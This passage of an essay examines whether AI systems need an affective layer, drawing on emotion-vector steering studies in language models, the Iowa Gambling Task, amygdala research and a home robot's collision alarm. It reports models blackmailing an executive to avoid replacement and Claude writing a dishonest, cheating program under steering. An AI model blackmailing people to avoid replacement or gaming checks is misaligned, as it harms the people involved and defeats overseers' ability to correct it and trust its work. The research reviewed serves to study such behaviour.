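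In other work, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models tested. At similar steering strengths, the size of the response ranged from a change of 17 units in one model to 7,591 in another. Most of this variation seems to come from the geometry of each model's activity, so a large response does not mean that a model represents emotion strongly.

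A LessWrong post, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, describes a small replication of the blackmail result in Gemma 3 12B. The model blackmailed the executive in 67% of runs without steering, 13% when steered towards calm and 80% when steered towards desperation. Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs, so the fall to 13% is much more convincing than the rise to 80%, which amounts to two or three extra cases of blackmail.

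The post also checked whether the model was still writing coherently. This was essential because, in an earlier attempt, removing a direction associated with the decision to blackmail had cut the blackmail rate to zero only because the model was producing gibberish. At double strength, steering towards calm eliminated blackmail and left 73% of the outputs coherent, while four random directions of the same strength left none coherent. That suggests the calm direction had a specific effect. However, the post did not test random directions at the lower strength, so the best result, a 13% blackmail rate with every output coherent, has no matching control.

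Negative emotions may be especially disruptive. Steering towards desperation at double strength left only 7% of that model's outputs coherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy kept the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. A researcher who finds that steering towards a negative emotion changes a model's decisions therefore needs to check whether the steering has just damaged the model's ability to decide.

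### Affect or knowledge about affect?

A person can know that someone is afraid without being afraid, and much of the criticism of these studies is that emotion vectors may be knowledge of this kind. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think the study of Claude found representations of emotion concepts. They argue that fear in people also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and that these changes last for the whole episode. They find no such changes in Claude, whose emotion vectors influence the next piece of text as any other feature of the context might.

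They are right that nobody has shown these wider effects. But the study did not measure whether attention narrows, so it does not support their claim that no narrowing occurs. Steering changes the activity that later layers receive and use to determine which parts of the text to draw on. Researchers could test whether a more active "afraid" vector makes a model attend more to the dangerous parts of a message.

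The demand for human-like reorganisation is also stricter than the functional definition of an affective layer. The emotion vectors change what the model does, but the case that they change what it learns is weaker, because a language model's connections usually stay fixed after training. Railton's affective system keeps adjusting throughout a person's life, so its closest parallel in a language model is training rather than everyday use.

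Williams raises a different problem, that the vectors are not specific to the assistant. The model uses the same two sets of vectors, one for whoever is speaking and one for the other party, whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or a character in a story. During the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became active while the model processed the executive's pleading emails, and only later in connection with the model's own situation.

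In Yoshida and Man's simulations, agents helped only if the designers had coupled one agent's drive to the other's. If the home robot's model represents its own character's fear and a client's fear in the same terms, it has part of what such a coupling requires, although nobody has shown that this produces care. The drawback is that an "afraid" signal might mean that a child is in danger, that the client is anxious about her daughter, or that the client is describing a frightening film. If an engineer connected that signal directly to the robot's wheels, the robot would sometimes stop when nobody was in danger.

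Williams thinks the evidence also fits preferences, judgements about value, or role-play. He describes a study by Han and colleagues, who trained a small language model to navigate a maze in which one symbol brought a reward and another a penalty. They extracted a direction for each outcome. Steering towards the penalty direction made the model express self-doubt, backtrack and refuse requests, even on tasks unrelated to mazes. Steering had the same effect on models that had never been trained on the maze, so the training seems to have used a direction that already existed. Williams compares this signal to a chess player's sense of who is winning, which need not involve pleasure or displeasure.

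That distinction matters for whether a model could suffer. It matters less for controlling a machine, where a dispassionate estimate that things are going badly might do everything a designer wants from affect. A more serious problem for a moral machine is that the signal tracks the model's own goals. In the blackmail scenario, things are going badly for the assistant because it is about to be replaced, and a stronger signal of failure would not make it give more weight to the executive's interests.

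Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, offer a simpler explanation for some steering effects. They found that the words a model uses to refuse differ in valence and arousal from the words it uses to comply. Steering might therefore make a refusal more likely by making refusal words more likely, without changing how the model evaluates the request. This could explain changes in refusal and sycophancy, which they tested in three models. It seems less able to explain why steering led Claude to write a dishonest program while its prose stayed composed.

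Another study that Williams discusses provides some of the strongest evidence that models use a shared scale of value. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in one model that tracked how much it preferred each task, and steering along this direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. But removing the direction hardly changed the model's ordinary choices, and steering had no effect in a larger model. The direction was probably only part of what determined the choices. This is roughly what one would expect if evaluation is spread through the network, which would also make a faulty evaluation hard to remove.

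### Whether the signal lasts

The emotion vectors in Claude are mostly local. They represent whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is about to produce, and don't track its mood over time. When Claude writes a story about a grieving character, the vectors represent that character's grief and may return to representing the assistant's state when the story ends. Anthropic stresses that none of its results show that a model feels anything.

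A signal that fades quickly can still have an effect later. Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested this in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* using two meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". A model wrote six short passages about being in each zone. The researchers then ran the finished text through the model again, adding a pleasant or unpleasant vector only while it processed the passages about one zone. They then switched the vector off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

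The visible text was the same in every condition. The conditions differed only in the stored results of earlier processing, which a language model keeps to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new word. These stored results shifted the choice towards a zone with a pleasant vector and away from one with an unpleasant vector, and stronger vectors had larger effects. Random vectors of the same strength had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The result was robust in five of the seven models.

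The trace seems to mark the zone rather than the model's own state, because the effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit. The kitchen robot's equivalent would be the mildly negative value it attaches to the doorway after its near miss, but the model's trace is less durable because it disappears with the stored conversation.

Berg and Kaiser also tested versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of its training. The effect was nearly absent when the model had only learned to predict text, and still small after it had learned to imitate good answers. It emerged mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. This supports the idea that learning to choose connects evaluation to action. It also complicates Anthropic's finding that Claude inherited its emotion vectors from learning to predict text, since a model may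 represent valence well before its choices depend on it.

### Glover's re-injected emotions

A model that loses its emotional traces at the end of a conversation can still keep a written record of what happened. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) asked whether restoring those traces along with the record would improve the model's choices. He modelled the experiment on Damasio's patients, who could describe risks but often chose badly.

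Glover used Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters that runs on a home computer. He first identified 310 features of its activity that responded to emotional passages but not to neutral ones. The memory then worked in four steps:

1. While the model processed an experience, the system recorded its internal activity and kept the 50 features that differed most from the average experience. Glover calls the resulting vector an "echo".
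2. The system also stored a description of the context, taken from an early layer of the network.
3. When a later situation resembled that context, the system retrieved the echo.
4. It added the echo to the activity in a late layer at every step while the model wrote its response.

In the decision test, the model had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been injured or delayed, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. The verbal record described these outcomes in the prompt. The task was harder because the model strongly preferred blue and whichever option came first.

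In a separate test, the model continued stories set in places that resembled either a dangerous warehouse district or a safe market. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how threatening each continuation was without being told which kind of memory the first model had. The slope in the table measures how sharply these ratings rose as the setting became more like the warehouse district.

| What the model had | Good choices, out of 40 responses | Slope of the threat ratings |
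|---|---|---|
| No memory | 20% | 0.56 |
| Emotion signal only | 22% | 0.80 |
| Verbal record only | 52% | 1.20 |
| Both | 80% | 1.13 |

Glover concludes that the emotion signal amplifies knowledge and does not replace it. The signal seemed to help the model act on what it knew when added to the verbal record, but on its own it did almost nothing to improve decisions. This result counts against any simple version of the view that affect is enough.

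The threat ratings do not show the same pattern. The signal alone helped the model distinguish dangerous places from safe ones, but adding it to the verbal record brought no further improvement. In the safe market, the average threat rating was 1.15 with the record alone and 1.80 with both, so the signal may have made the market seem slightly less safe.

The 80% should be treated with caution, partly because the samples are small. A standard 95% confidence interval for the gain from 52% to 80% runs from about 8 to 47 percentage points, so the true benefit could be modest. Glover also chose the signal's strength after trying a range of values on the decision task. Weaker signals had no effect, and good choices jumped from 15% to 67% at the strength he used, which was four times that in the threat test.

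At that strength, about half of the model's responses drifted into unrelated stories. Glover gives a milder example from an earlier test, in which the model received a "love" signal and was asked what to do that evening. It sensibly suggested dinner and painting, then wrote "McQuack! Let's see...". The decision percentages cover only valid responses. If the disrupted responses contained no usable choice, a model with both kinds of memory would have chosen well in only about 40% of all attempts.

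The results also depend heavily on the order of the options. Glover collected half of the responses with the blue path first, and in that order the model chose well 10% of the time with the verbal record alone and 70% with both. Subtracting these results from the totals shows that in the other order it chose well about 19 times out of 20 with the record alone and 18 out of 20 with both. The whole gain therefore came from the blue-first prompts, where the model had to overcome both of its habits.

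This suggests a less interesting explanation, that a strong push of any kind might have weakened the model's habits enough for the verbal record to determine the choice. However, random scrambling probably would have moved the choices towards 50%, and the emotion signal alone did not. But a push too weak to break a habit by itself might still change the choice when the prompt already favours the red path.

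Injecting a non-emotional signal of equal strength would help to settle the question, but Glover reports no such test. If a signal about cooking or grammar also raised good choices to 80%, the experiment would provide little evidence about affect. Berg and Kaiser's random vectors show that such a control is practical. Glover also doesn't report what happens to decisions when the system injects the wrong emotion, such as joy about the blue path.

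Even if the result holds up, it gives mixed support to the one-system view. Glover made the signal from features the network had already learned, so he did not have to design an emotion. But he had to add the memory of past evaluations, the rule for matching contexts and the mechanism that returns the signal to the network. In that sense, the part that improved the decisions was a separate layer.

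### One network or two processes?

A supporter of two layers could argue that language models also support their view. The "afraid" signal appears before the model starts its reply, while extended reasoning takes hundreds or thousands of words. These models therefore seem to have a fast process and a slow one, even though both run in the same network. The two sides would then disagree mostly about whether engineers should build the fast process separately, and who sets the balance between the two processes.

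In one learned system, training sets the balance between evaluation and reasoning, and the two can influence each other at every step. A designer can strengthen the connection by training the network to give quickly the answers it first reached slowly. But engineers cannot look up how much weight the system gives the client's distress relative to the daughter's right to know. Steering offers some control, although the experiments with anger and desperation show that stronger steering can produce a different kind of bad behaviour or incoherent behaviour.

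The best reason to build a separate alarm may be that it can fail independently of the network. Suppose the home robot's network mistakes the child for a large dog that usually keeps out of its way. Its sense of danger and its reasoning would both rely on that mistake, so neither could correct the other. A simple distance sensor with its own connection to the brakes would still detect something moving towards the pan. Monitoring the network's emotion vectors would not protect the child in the same way, because a network that has not recognised the danger has no fear signal to monitor.

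## What the human evidence supports

Designers often defend an affective layer or a separate alarm by pointing out that people seem to have one. Wallach and colleagues compared LIDA's alarm with a fast pathway in the brain, Glover modelled his memory experiment on Damasio's patients, and Coeckelbergh considered the worry that robots without emotions would be like psychopaths. Each comparison draws on a different line of research, and some of the findings have held up much better than others.

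### Damasio's patients

Damasio developed the idea of somatic markers to explain the effects of damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes a patient, EVR, who lost this area on both sides because of a brain tumour. He still did well on tests of reasoning, memory and social knowledge, but he could not plan for the future and tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners. Patients like EVR also had difficulty expressing emotion and experiencing feelings, and Damasio suspected that this caused their bad decisions.

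Damasio proposed that when a healthy person considers an option, the body reacts according to how similar options have turned out before. A bad reaction can rule out an option early, so the person has to reason about only the few that look promising. The brain can also simulate the body's reaction without waiting for it, which he calls an "as-if loop".

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's laboratory in Iowa tested this idea with a card game. Players receive $2,000 in play money and pick cards from four decks. They win money on every card, but some cards also carry a penalty. Players don't know in advance that the game ends after 100 cards.

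| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | Lose $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Lose $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, from $25 to $75 | Win $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Win $250 |

In the first experiment, 44 healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with ventromedial damage went on preferring A and B. Researchers then measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Healthy players developed a larger response just before picking from a bad deck than before picking from a good one. Seven patients reacted to wins and penalties but never developed the response before choosing.

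In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the laboratory also interrupted the game to ask players what they knew. On average, the ten healthy players reported a hunch about the decks at around the 50th card and a clear understanding at around the 80th. They had begun to prefer the good decks, and to sweat before choosing the bad ones, before they reported any hunch. About 30% of the healthy players never reached a clear understanding but still played normally. Half of the six patients reached a clear understanding but kept choosing badly.

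The researchers concluded that unconscious signals guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without those signals. The second conclusion matters more for machines. A robot may have no distinction between conscious and unconscious knowledge, but its designers would want to know whether it could work out the right action and still fail to take it.

### What the players knew

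Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they reported. The Iowa researchers had asked them to tell everything they knew and felt about the game. People often leave things out when answering such open questions, especially things they are unsure of.

Maia and McClelland gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire. After the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, the second group rated each deck, estimated its average result, and said which deck they would choose if they had to stick with one. Their choices were similar to those of the first group, so the extra questions probably did not teach them the game.

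At every interruption, including the first, most students in the second group could identify a good deck. They identified good decks more reliably than they chose them, perhaps because some were still exploring or taking risks. Nearly all of those who chose well could also estimate the decks' results accurately enough to justify the choice.

Maia and McClelland counted a deck as good if it was among the best two in that student's experience so far. This is fairer than the original scoring because the $100 decks are better early in the game. They also point out that the Iowa data on good choices before any hunch were not statistically significant.

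These results remove most of the support for the claim that bodily signals come before knowledge. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that the results don't show that the students used their knowledge to choose, and the experiment did not measure skin conductance. The game also makes explicit reasoning easy, because players can take as long as they like and see each result as a number. An agent responding to a child running into a kitchen has neither advantage, so the game provides little evidence either way about emergencies.

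Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that the hypothesis never required the signals to come first. Its central claim, they wrote, is that emotional signals help reasoning, whether or not people are conscious of them. Dunn and colleagues regard this as a retreat from the laboratory's earlier statements and think it makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from other accounts of decision-making.

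### Why the patients chose badly

The patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway are better evidence for the hypothesis. But the order of the cards could also explain their choices. Deck B pays $100 repeatedly before its first penalty, so players learn to like it and then have to change their minds. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients could not give up a habit that had earned them money at first.

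Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this with a version of the game that changed only the order of the cards, so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy players. This is hard to explain if the patients lacked a general ability to mark options as good or bad, because they still had to learn which decks lose money.

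Bechara and colleagues object that dropping a habit requires a stop signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They add that the patients leave a bad deck after a penalty, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner and more often. In a mathematical model of the patients' choices, the latest outcome had more influence than the whole record of past outcomes.

Both sides could be partly right, because a stored value that reflected all the earlier penalties would help a player avoid deck B. But this explanation would work even if the value didn't come from the body. The stop signal also has a narrower role than the one Damasio first proposed for somatic markers, which were supposed to help people with complicated decisions in general.

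Glover's experiment fits the narrower account surprisingly well, because his emotion signal helped the language model only where the model had two habits to overcome. If the resemblance is more than a coincidence, a designer might get the same benefit from any mechanism that weakens a habit once the evidence counts against it.

### Whether the signal comes from the body

If markers come from the body, people who receive less feedback from their bodies should play badly. Dunn and colleagues review several tests of this prediction:

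| Players | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 people with nerve damage that reduces feedback to the brain | Slightly worse than healthy players, but the laboratory published only a conference abstract |
| 6 people with pure autonomic failure, who lack the automatic responses of the body | Better than healthy players |
| People with spinal cord injuries at the neck | No worse than healthy players |
| People with epilepsy, with and without stimulation of the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the body to the brain | No overall difference |

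These results seriously weaken the bodily version of the hypothesis but don't quite refute it. Someone with a spinal injury still gets feedback from the face and through hormones, and the as-if loop might replace whatever is missing. Dunn and colleagues object that this makes the theory nearly impossible to disprove, because no experiment could block every route at once. A more recent review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, is harsher, treating Damasio's proposal as a weakened revival of a nineteenth-century theory that already had the evidence against it.

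The meaning of the skin response is also unclear. Tomb and colleagues rearranged the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and penalties. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing from them. The response may therefore reflect the size of the possible win or loss. In the terms used for emotion vectors, it would measure arousal without valence, so a player with only this signal could not tell whether to take the card or avoid it.

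Many players also do well without the signal. When Crone and colleagues divided 96 students into three groups by performance, only the best group sweated more before choosing a bad deck, although the middle group had learned the game too. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between the anticipatory response and performance. Duplessis et al. (2025) cite this as evidence that the response influences decisions, but the correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation between players and would also appear if players sweated because they already knew that a deck was risky.

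Newer tests have mostly failed to support the somatic marker hypothesis. In *Go for broke*, Russo (2017) describes an experiment that asked some players to lose money, which reversed which decks they should avoid. These players learned to do this, but their skin responses did not consistently mark the decks that were now wrong. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports several further tests, in a task where the odds changed over time, and none supported the hypothesis.

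People with normal intelligence can fail to act on what they know, and stored evaluations of past outcomes probably help to prevent this. The evidence gives much less support to a somatic layer. Even Damasio's as-if loop implies that the brain can manage with a simulated body, so a robot that used stored values and never checked its own temperature or battery level would be consistent with his theory.

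### The fast route to the amygdala

The idea of a fast alarm comes more from research on fear. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who worked mainly with rats, found two routes by which signals about a threatening sound can reach the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is important for detecting danger. One route passes through the cortex, which analyses the sound in detail. The other, the "low road", runs directly from the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, and delivers a rougher signal sooner.

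Many researchers believe that human vision has a similar shortcut. *An auditory "low road" for threat processing in humans* describes the usual account, in which the shortcut carries mainly coarse information, like that in a blurred photograph. Some of the evidence comes from people blinded by damage to the visual cortex. Their amygdalas still respond to fearful faces they cannot consciously see, mostly to the faces' coarse features.

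The best timing data come from people with epilepsy whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains before surgery. In 2016, Constantino Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues reported that the amygdala began to respond to fearful faces 74 milliseconds after they appeared. It did not respond this early to happy or neutral faces, or to fearful faces filtered to show only fine detail. The visual cortex responded to fear considerably later.

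Animal recordings are consistent with this. *Fast Detection of Snakes and Emotional Faces in the Macaque Amygdala* reports that the activity of 95 amygdala neurons distinguished snakes and emotional faces within 100 milliseconds, and that the response to snakes depended on coarse information.

However, a fast response in the amygdala does not prove that the signal bypassed the cortex. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* reports that cells in the visual cortex can respond selectively to shapes, faces and categories of object within 70 to 100 milliseconds. The cortex might therefore recognise a face about as early as the amygdala reacts to it. The review also notes that many earlier studies used brain scanners too slow to show which area responded first.

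The evidence about coarse information is also mixed. *Investigating the hemiretinal asymmetry in emotion processing* measured electrical activity from the scalp and found that the brain processed fearful faces quickly whether the pictures contained coarse or fine detail. It processed coarse pictures faster than fine ones only when the faces were neutral, which is the opposite of what a special channel for blurred threats would produce.

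Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs argued in 2010 that the contrast between a low road and a high road is too simple. In their view, visual signals travel along many routes at once, some of which skip stages of the cortex, and the amygdala works with large parts of the cortex to evaluate what matters to the animal. In *A multi-pathway hypothesis for human visual fear signaling*, Silverstein and Ingvar (2015) propose a concrete version of such a view, with five pathways for visual fear, only one of which avoids the cortex. Of the other four, one runs directly from a late visual area to the amygdala, and three pass through frontal areas, including one that regulates the response.

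People therefore evaluate some threats very quickly, but the research does not clearly support the design LIDA borrowed, in which a single alarm pathway bypasses everything else. Pathways that share stages and correct each other would be more like the single learned network described in the previous section. LIDA's estimate of under 50 milliseconds for an alarm may also be too low, because the earliest amygdala response in the epilepsy patients came at 74 milliseconds, and any movement would come later.

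Most of these experiments also use faces and snakes, which were already informative or dangerous to our distant ancestors. Weidner, Götze and colleagues (2026) note in *Distinct Visual Pathways of Threat Retrieval in Fear‐Conditioned Faces* that it was unknown whether the fast, coarse signal extends to things people have only learned to fear. Their own experiment also used faces, which had become threatening through training. The home-care robot has to recognise that a child, a pan of boiling water and a certain direction of movement are dangerous together. Studies of fearful faces don't show that the human amygdala can recognise such a combination in a tenth of a second.

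### Greene's two processes

Damasio's game and LeDoux's rat experiments involve loss and danger, but not morality. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, applied a similar division to moral judgement. He asked people about trolley problems, including one in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path.

According to Greene's theory, a fast emotional response produces the judgement that pushing the man is wrong, however many lives it would save. Philosophers call such judgements deontological, because people usually defend them by appealing to rights or duties. A slower, controlled process adds up the consequences and produces the utilitarian judgement that one death is better than five.

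Two early studies supported the theory. In 2008, Greene and colleagues had people judge such dilemmas while watching for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. The extra task slowed utilitarian judgements but not deontological ones. It did not make utilitarian judgements rarer, though, so people who needed more time apparently took it and reached the same answer.

In 2007, Michael Koenigs, Damasio and others reported that six patients with ventromedial damage were unusually willing to approve of harming one person to save several when the harm was direct and emotionally repellent. They answered other dilemmas much as healthy people did. This result is the clearest sign that emotion normally restrains people from doing harm for the greater good. But the study covered only six such patients, who were answering questions about imaginary cases. It also doesn't show whether the restraint improves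 people's judgement, since a utilitarian could conclude that the damage had removed a bias.

If the deontological answer is fast and the utilitarian one is slow, people who are in a hurry or distracted should give more deontological answers. The lecture *Mixed Evidence for a Dual-Process Theory of Ethical Cognition* compares four tests of this prediction, and their results conflict. Suter and Hertwig gave some people at most eight seconds to read the question, think and answer. These people were more likely to refuse to sacrifice someone, but only in direct, personal dilemmas where harming the victim was the means of saving the others. Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo found instead that time pressure favoured the utilitarian answer.

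Gawronski and colleagues identified a flaw in the usual dilemmas. Someone who refuses to push the man may be following a rule against killing, or may simply prefer to do nothing. They separated these motives and gave some people an extra mental task instead of a deadline. The task made people more inclined to do nothing but no more likely to follow the rule. This difference matters for robots because a general preference for doing nothing is fairly safe in a questionnaire, but not in a robot that is already moving with a pan of boiling water.

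In experiments published in 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the order of the two processes more directly. People gave a first answer under a deadline while holding a pattern in memory, then answered the same dilemma again with no deadline and nothing to remember. In the great majority of cases, people whose final answer was utilitarian had also given that answer the first time. If Greene were right, most of them would have started with the deontological answer and then corrected it.

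Participants may still have done some reasoning before the deadline. But the result suggests that "save the greater number" can also be an intuition, and that people often feel both pulls at once. Deliberation would then help them choose between two fast responses or justify one. A designer who gave the affective layer all the prohibitions and the planner all the arithmetic would be copying the part of Greene's theory that the evidence supports least.

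There is also little evidence that a passing emotion changes a moral judgement much. The lecture notes *Does emotion influence moral judgment or merely motivate morally relevant action?* cite Landy and Goodwin's review of experiments in which people judged wrongdoing while feeling disgusted for an unrelated reason. The disgust had at best a small effect on their judgements. The notes compare moral feelings to the taste of bitterness, which is a useful warning of poison but unreliable on its own, since many bitter foods are good and many poisons aren't bitter.

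Feelings may instead shape moral views over time. Someone who feels bad after repeated acts of cruelty may come to believe that cruelty is wrong, and later apply this belief without any strong feeling. This resembles Railton's account of affect as a way of learning. It would give more support to using affective signals to train a machine's deliberative system or revise its rules than to letting them interrupt each decision.

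### Whether psychopaths judge differently or care less

Psychopaths seem to be a natural experiment in reasoning without moral emotion. If they make the same moral judgements as other people but still do harm, affect may be necessary for acting on those judgements. If their judgements are also abnormal, affect may be necessary for knowing right from wrong.

A 1995 study by James Blair supported the second possibility. Blair asked offenders about moral offences, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, while talking would then be fine. The psychopaths in the study did not make this distinction. Surprisingly, they treated both as wrong regardless of permission, possibly because prisoners want to look reformed.

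In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed the incentive to condemn every act on a list by telling prisoners how many of the acts were moral offences. Under these conditions, a prisoner's overall psychopathy score did not predict how well he distinguished the moral offences from the other acts.

Sacrificial dilemmas have also produced conflicting results. In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that a small group of psychopathic offenders judged them much as other offenders and healthy people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Two years later, Koenigs and colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners endorsed more of the harmful actions. When the harm was direct and personal, only the psychopaths with low anxiety did so.

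The gambling task doesn't settle the question. Two studies that Dunn and colleagues list tested people with different levels of psychopathy, with conflicting results. In one, 16 people with many psychopathic traits preferred the bad decks and 16 with few did not. In the other, all 157 offenders tended to prefer the bad decks, and their performance depended on their anxiety rather than their psychopathy.

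Any difference in moral judgement between psychopaths and other people is probably too small to explain how badly some psychopaths behave, which favours the view that they mostly care less about whether an act is wrong. But this is better evidence that a moral agent needs motivation than that it needs a fast affective process. A psychopath who knows that fraud is wrong gives that fact little weight when he decides what to do, whereas designers can directly set how much weight a robot's planner gives it.

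### Which human limits a machine shares

People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and some experiments suggest that this limit matters even in the gambling task. When Hinson and colleagues made players remember a string of digits during a harder version of the game, the players chose worse and did not develop the usual skin responses. Turnbull and colleagues tested 75 players on the original version and found no clear effect of a second task. If the first result is right, the anticipatory signal cannot be much of a substitute for working memory, because people need working memory to acquire it.

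A short computer program could choose among the four decks without this difficulty by recording every result, keeping an average for each deck and choosing the deck with the highest average. It would have no body, and it would switch decks as soon as another had a higher average. The averages would be cached values, so the program would arguably have a very simple affective layer, although most people would regard it as ordinary record-keeping.

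The program would still rate deck B highly at first, because every card it had seen from that deck would have won $100. Perfect memory doesn't help with a penalty that hasn't happened yet. People have the same limit, but it is more serious in a home than in a card game, because a robot must not learn how dangerous a doorway is by scalding children. People manage partly because evolution prepared them for some dangers and other people warn them about the rest. A designer can give a machine similar help through simulations, written rules or training on human text, none of which has to take the form of an emotion.

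Machines also face the problem that Damasio thought somatic markers solve, which resembles the frame problem. They have too many options to examine each in detail, so they have to discard most of them quickly. The human evidence suggests that learned evaluations can do this, but it does not show that they do it better than the search methods engineers already use.

The gap between knowing and doing depends on how the machine works. Arkin's governor leaves no step at which the robot could identify an action as forbidden and take it anyway, but language models can show such a gap. Claude could write calm, methodical reasoning while a learned signal pushed it towards cheating, and Glover's model often chose the dangerous path despite having a record of the injuries. Damasio's patients may therefore be a better guide to language models than to robots that run on explicit rules.

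Other parts of the human arrangement look like accidents of history. The direct route to the amygdala is very old and exists in most vertebrates, and evolution could only add to it. Its coarse picture is useful to an animal whose detailed vision takes longer. Engineers face a similar trade-off when a small detector is faster than a large network, but they can measure the speed of both on the robot's own hardware. If the large network can recognise the child in time, they have no reason to add the small detector just because people may have a similar route.

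## When speed decides: time limits and the cost of false alarms

Deliberation can prevent errors that a quick response would make, but the situation may get worse while the robot deliberates. A robot should therefore deliberate only if the expected loss from the errors it would prevent exceeds the loss caused by waiting:

(*q* − *d*) × *L* > *W*

Here *q* is the probability that the quick response is wrong, *d* is the probability that the deliberate one is wrong, *L* is the loss from an error, and *W* is the expected loss from the delay.

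For the missed dose, *W* probably stays close to zero until the daughter phones, unless the client needs the medicine urgently. While *W* is that low, even a small improvement in the robot's answer is worth several minutes of thought. In the kitchen, *W* also starts close to zero, but it jumps after a fraction of a second, when the robot can no longer stop before reaching the child.

### How long the robot has

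Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second when it detects a child standing 0.6 metres ahead, and it can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It travels at full speed until it responds, and then needs another 0.25 metres to stop:

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

| Response time | Distance before braking | Total distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 0.05 m | 0.30 m | Stops 30 cm from the child |
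| 300 milliseconds | 0.30 m | 0.55 m | Stops 5 cm from the child |
| 2 seconds | 2.00 m | 2.25 m | Hits the child before braking |

The robot has 350 milliseconds to respond. Two seconds of deliberation would be too slow, but a robot that matched LIDA's estimates for people could stop in time with either its alarm or its ordinary cycle. Having the alarm changes the outcome only if the robot first detects the child between 0.30 and 0.55 metres away, because the alarm is also too late at shorter distances and the ordinary cycle is fast enough at longer ones. The value of a separate alarm therefore depends on how often children appear within that 25-centimetre band, which may be quite often if the robot's route passes close to a doorway.

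These figures assume that the child stands still. If the child keeps running towards the robot at 2 metres per second, the robot needs a gap of 1.4 metres to avoid a collision, even with the 50-millisecond alarm, because the child covers 1.1 metres while the robot responds and brakes. With a gap of only 0.6 metres, braking alone would fail, and the robot would have to swerve or move the pan out of the way.

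Designers can also give the robot more time by making it drive slowly whenever it carries something hot. At half the speed, it would have about 1.1 seconds to respond to a standing child 0.6 metres away, three times as long as before. Below about 0.29 metres per second, it could deliberate for the full two seconds and still stop in time. The client would wait longer for her tea, but this may be worthwhile if the robot has to make fewer decisions in a hurry.

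### How sure an alarm has to be

A fast detector will sometimes be wrong, and stopping for no reason has a cost too. If *p* is the probability that a threat is real, the expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of carrying on is *p* times the cost of a miss. Assuming that the robot can still stop in time, stopping is the cheaper choice when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

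If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a threat exceeds about 0.1%. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%. The ratio might be that low if a sudden stop would spill boiling water on the client.

An accurate detector can easily fall between these thresholds. Suppose a threat is present in 1 of every 10,000 moments, and the detector catches 99% of threats but goes off in 1% of harmless moments. In a million moments, it catches 99 of the 100 threats and raises 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are true.

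That is enough to justify stopping when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but not when it is 10 times as bad. The break-even ratio is about 101. Raising the detection rate would barely help, since the detector already catches nearly everything. To justify an immediate stop at a ratio of 10, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

False alarms also add up. A robot that evaluated the scene ten times a second would raise one about every ten seconds, and its owner would probably switch the alarm off within a day.

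Besides stopping or ignoring the alarm, the robot can look again, for example by checking whether the moving shape is a child and whether anyone is standing where the water would land. Suppose this check correctly classifies 95% of threats and 95% of harmless scenes, and its errors are independent of the detector's. The table gives the average loss per alarm, counting a false alarm as 1 and leaving out the computation the check requires.

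| Response to an alarm | If a miss costs 10 | If a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ignore it | 0.10 | 9.80 |
| Check first and finish in time | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Check first and finish too late | 0.15 | 9.85 |

When the loss from a miss is 10, checking is the best response if the robot has time. It remains better than ignoring the alarm even if the check comes too late for almost half of the real threats. When the loss is 1,000, stopping at once is better than checking if the check would come too late for more than about 5% of real threats.

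A check is less useful if it repeats the detector's mistakes, so it should use a different sensor where possible. The robot could also slow down gently during the check, which would give it more time, and would spill less water than a full stop.

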